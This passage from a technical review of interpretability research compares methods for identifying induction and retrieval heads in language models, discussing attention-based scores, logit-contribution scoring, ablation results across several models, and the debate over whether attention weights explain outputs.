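#### Matching without copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) show a clearer separation in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained one 1-billion-parameter model normally and another with no training signal at the 31.7% of positions where an induction head could have predicted the next token. The second model's accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66% lower.

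Some of its heads still attended to the right place. Only one of 128 ever scored above 80% on the induction score, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, but others had moderate scores. To test what these heads did, the researchers took the ten with the highest scores and replaced each one's output at the last token with an average. Six of the ten had been lowering the probability of the correct token, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model. Anyone who picks induction heads by attention alone will probably include a few that lower the correct token's probability.

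Part of the pattern may come from chance features of the untrained network. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer with a good previous-token head from a partly trained model and inserted it into the same model before any training. The highest induction score among heads in later layers rose from 0.076 to a still very low 0.122, but several of the heads whose scores rose were among the strongest at the end of training. Once information about the previous token is available, a head with suitable random weights will attend slightly more to the right place, even before training has affected how it uses the information there.

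### How detectors choose retrieval heads

The same problem arises in long texts. Researchers hide a short fact, the "needle", in thousands of tokens of unrelated text and ask the model about it. Retrieval heads are the heads that help bring the fact into the answer. Wenhao Wu and colleagues introduced the original score for these heads, which counts how often a head's strongest attention falls on the needle token that matches the one the model is generating.

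Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, used a quicker substitute, the argmax proxy. His needles have the form "The secret passphrase is" followed by five random characters. For $n$ prompts, the score of a head is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n} \left[\,\arg\max_j A^{(p)}_{ij} \in \text{needle}_p\,\right],$$

where $i$ is the position at which the answer begins and the bracket is 1 when the statement inside it is true. A head that scores above 0.1 counts as a retrieval head.

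Bayram compared this with a stricter copy score, which measures how much attention goes from the answer tokens back to the needle when the experimenter supplies the correct answer one token at a time. Both of his scores measure only attention. Wang and colleagues used an unrelated measure, also called a copy score, which multiplies out a head's weights to see what the head writes.

One might expect two attention scores on the same task to agree. In OLMo-2-7B, their rank correlation was 0.54. If each score picks a list of the same length, the heads on both lists made up 47% of all the heads on either. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was 22%, which means that the lists shared only about a third of their members. (A rank correlation isn't useful for Qwen, because 86% of its heads scored exactly zero.)

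Yet the selected heads matter as a group. When Bayram masked the 87 heads that the argmax proxy had selected in OLMo, the model's passphrase recall fell from 1.00 to 0.00. Masking 87 random heads did not change recall. He found the same contrast in Qwen.

These results are compatible. Masking a large group of heads shows that the group contains something the model needs, but some of those heads may contribute nothing, and the group may leave out other necessary heads. Two quite different groups could both pass the test if they shared a few important heads.

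A further experiment comes closer to testing the match. In the retrieval heads, Bayram zeroed the coordinates that rotary position encoding rotates most slowly. Zeroing 32 of 128 coordinates this way cut recall from 1.00 to 0.18, while zeroing 32 random coordinates left it at 0.98. The edit changes how the heads score positions without changing their value vectors. But it weakens a match rather than creating a new one, so it doesn't show where attention would go if a key were changed.

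The choice of detector affected one of the controls. In Mistral, the edit didn't at first seem specific to retrieval heads when they were selected with the argmax proxy, but it did when they were selected with the copy score. A researcher who had only the argmax proxy could have reported a failed causal test when the problem was the list of heads.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HeadMem*, used another attention score to store a compact index of a long document before knowing what anyone would ask about it. They computed the document's keys in advance, fed the model each question on its own, and ranked heads by how much attention the question's tokens would put on the answer. They kept 16 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B.

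They then masked heads while the model read documents in the normal way.

| Model and heads masked | Score before | Detected heads masked | Random heads masked (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16 | 82.5 | 54.4 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 64 | 82.5 | 7.1 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 16 | 71.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |

The heads chosen by their attention are causally important here, and depth doesn't explain the difference from the random sets, which came from the same layers. In the second row, masking 64 random heads removed more than a third of the score, so a large drop after a large ablation proves little on its own. The first 16 heads are also far from the whole mechanism, since the model still scored 54.4 without them.

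The same detector found heads that work differently in Llama and Qwen2.5. The Llama heads tend to attend to the token after a match, as induction heads do, while the Qwen2.5 heads attend to the matching token itself. Editing keys at the same position relative to the match would probably have a strong effect in one model and almost none in the other.

### Retrieval that attention checks miss

All of these scores assume that a head retrieves an answer by attending to it. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) studied questions where this is often false. Suppose a passage connects someone called Yuki with the Eiffel Tower, and the answer to the question is "Yuki". After the model has read the passage, the state at "Eiffel Tower" may contain information about Yuki, so a head could attend there and write "Yuki". The head would get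 no credit under the original score, because it attends to a different word from the one the model generates.

Their score includes the value. The contribution that a head reading at position $i$ makes to the correct answer $y$ from position $j$ is

$$\phi_j = A_{ij}\; u_y^\top W_O v_j,$$

where $u_y$ is the direction in the residual stream that raises the score of $y$. They add up the contributions from the needle and subtract the average contribution from a stretch of the same length elsewhere in the text. The subtraction removes heads that favour the answer wherever they attend. In their illustration, one head gives the needle 0.30 of its attention and contributes nothing to the answer, while another gives it 0.08 and contributes 1.3.

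The causal test replaced each selected head's query with that head's average query over other prompts whenever the model generated a token. This ablation is more specific than replacing the head's output, because it leaves the keys and values unchanged and removes only the part of the query specific to the current prompt. It would have little effect on a head that attends to the same place regardless of the question.

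The table shows ROUGE-L results for 50 heads in Qwen3-8B. ROUGE-L measures how closely the model's wording matches the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| How the heads were chosen | Score after ablation |
|---|---|
| No heads ablated | 0.401 |
| Original score, on questions with literal answers | 0.292 |
| Original score, on the non-literal questions | 0.337 |
| Attention to the needle minus attention elsewhere | 0.148 |
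| Contribution to the answer | 0.000 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402, over the range of group sizes tested.

The method selects heads that write the answer, so Gema and colleagues tested whether removing any such head would make the answer less likely. They ablated other heads that also write strongly towards the answer, but mostly from text outside the needle, and this had little effect. The selected heads also aren't needed for everything the model does, since recall of well-known facts and simple arithmetic stayed close to normal without them.

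The method in the fourth row uses the same subtraction as the new score but leaves out the values, and it does much better than the original. Some of the improvement therefore comes from a better comparison, not from looking at what the head writes. Across six models, including the values gave clearly better results in three, similar results in two, and worse results in Gemma-3-27B. Ablating 20 heads in Gemma-3-27B lowered the model's score to 0.118 when the heads were chosen by attention, but only to 0.369 when they were chosen by contribution. Including the values makes the method more reliable across models, but it doesn't always find the more important heads.

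It also doesn't settle what any one head does. When the researchers ranked heads by activation patching instead, only two of the top ten were the same in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. They treat the selected heads as a circuit that matters collectively, which seems right. The score also measures only what a head adds directly to the answer, so it could miss a head that passes information to a later head.

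A head can also copy literal content from a position that an attention check doesn't cover. Before settling on their main method, Şahin and colleagues tried to prevent copying by penalising the induction pattern during training, at the positions in the text where an induction head would normally attend. The pattern weakened, but the models still learned to copy repeated random tokens, using heads that attended one position further along.

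In "red 4 blue 7 red", an ordinary induction head attends from the last "red" to "4". A head in the penalised model would attend to "blue" instead. It can still retrieve "4" from there, because earlier heads pass information about each token to the next position. Its induction score would be near zero. Swapping the values at "4" and "7" could also have no effect, even if the lookup claim were true of the head, because the head would be reading values from the tokens after them.

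HeadMem has a similar limitation. One of its tests gives a chain of statements in which each variable takes its value from the one before, so only the first statement contains the number in the question. The 16 detected heads could find that statement but never selected the whole chain of five. In documents of 128,000 tokens, Llama scored 35.8 when it reread only the passages these heads had selected, and 60.8 when it had the full document. When Ma and colleagues added the missing statements to the selection, the score rose to 98.8. So with the full document, the model can find some later links that a single match on the question's words misses. Other heads might do this, or the same heads might do it with queries formed after the first link.

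### Does attention explain the output?

These results bear on an older argument. Gema and colleagues trace it to 2019, when Jain and Wallace, and separately Serrano and Smith, questioned whether attention weights faithfully explain a model's output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. In 2020, Bastings and Filippova argued that gradient-based methods are a better guide to which words matter.

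There is a strong case against judging an individual head by its attention. The attention weight is only one factor in what a head writes, so heads with identical weights can raise a word's score, lower it or leave it unchanged. In GPT-2 small, for example, name movers and negative name movers have similar attention patterns but opposite effects on the score of the name they attend to. Later parts of the model can also cancel or replace what a head writes, and even a sharp attention map shows neither this nor the direction of the head's effect.

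Defenders of attention weights as evidence can reply that the weights are part of the computation, since they directly multiply the values. If a head gives a position no weight, it can't read anything from that position at that step. The weights can correctly show where a head reads even if they don't show how it affects the answer. Researchers have also used attention scores to find groups of heads that models need to recall a passphrase.

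Both arguments are sound, but the second supports a narrower claim than people often make from attention maps. A weight near zero rules out a direct reading by that head, while a large weight shows only that the head could use the information at that position. A large weight also doesn't reliably show which token the information came from, because the model may have stored "4" in the state at "blue".
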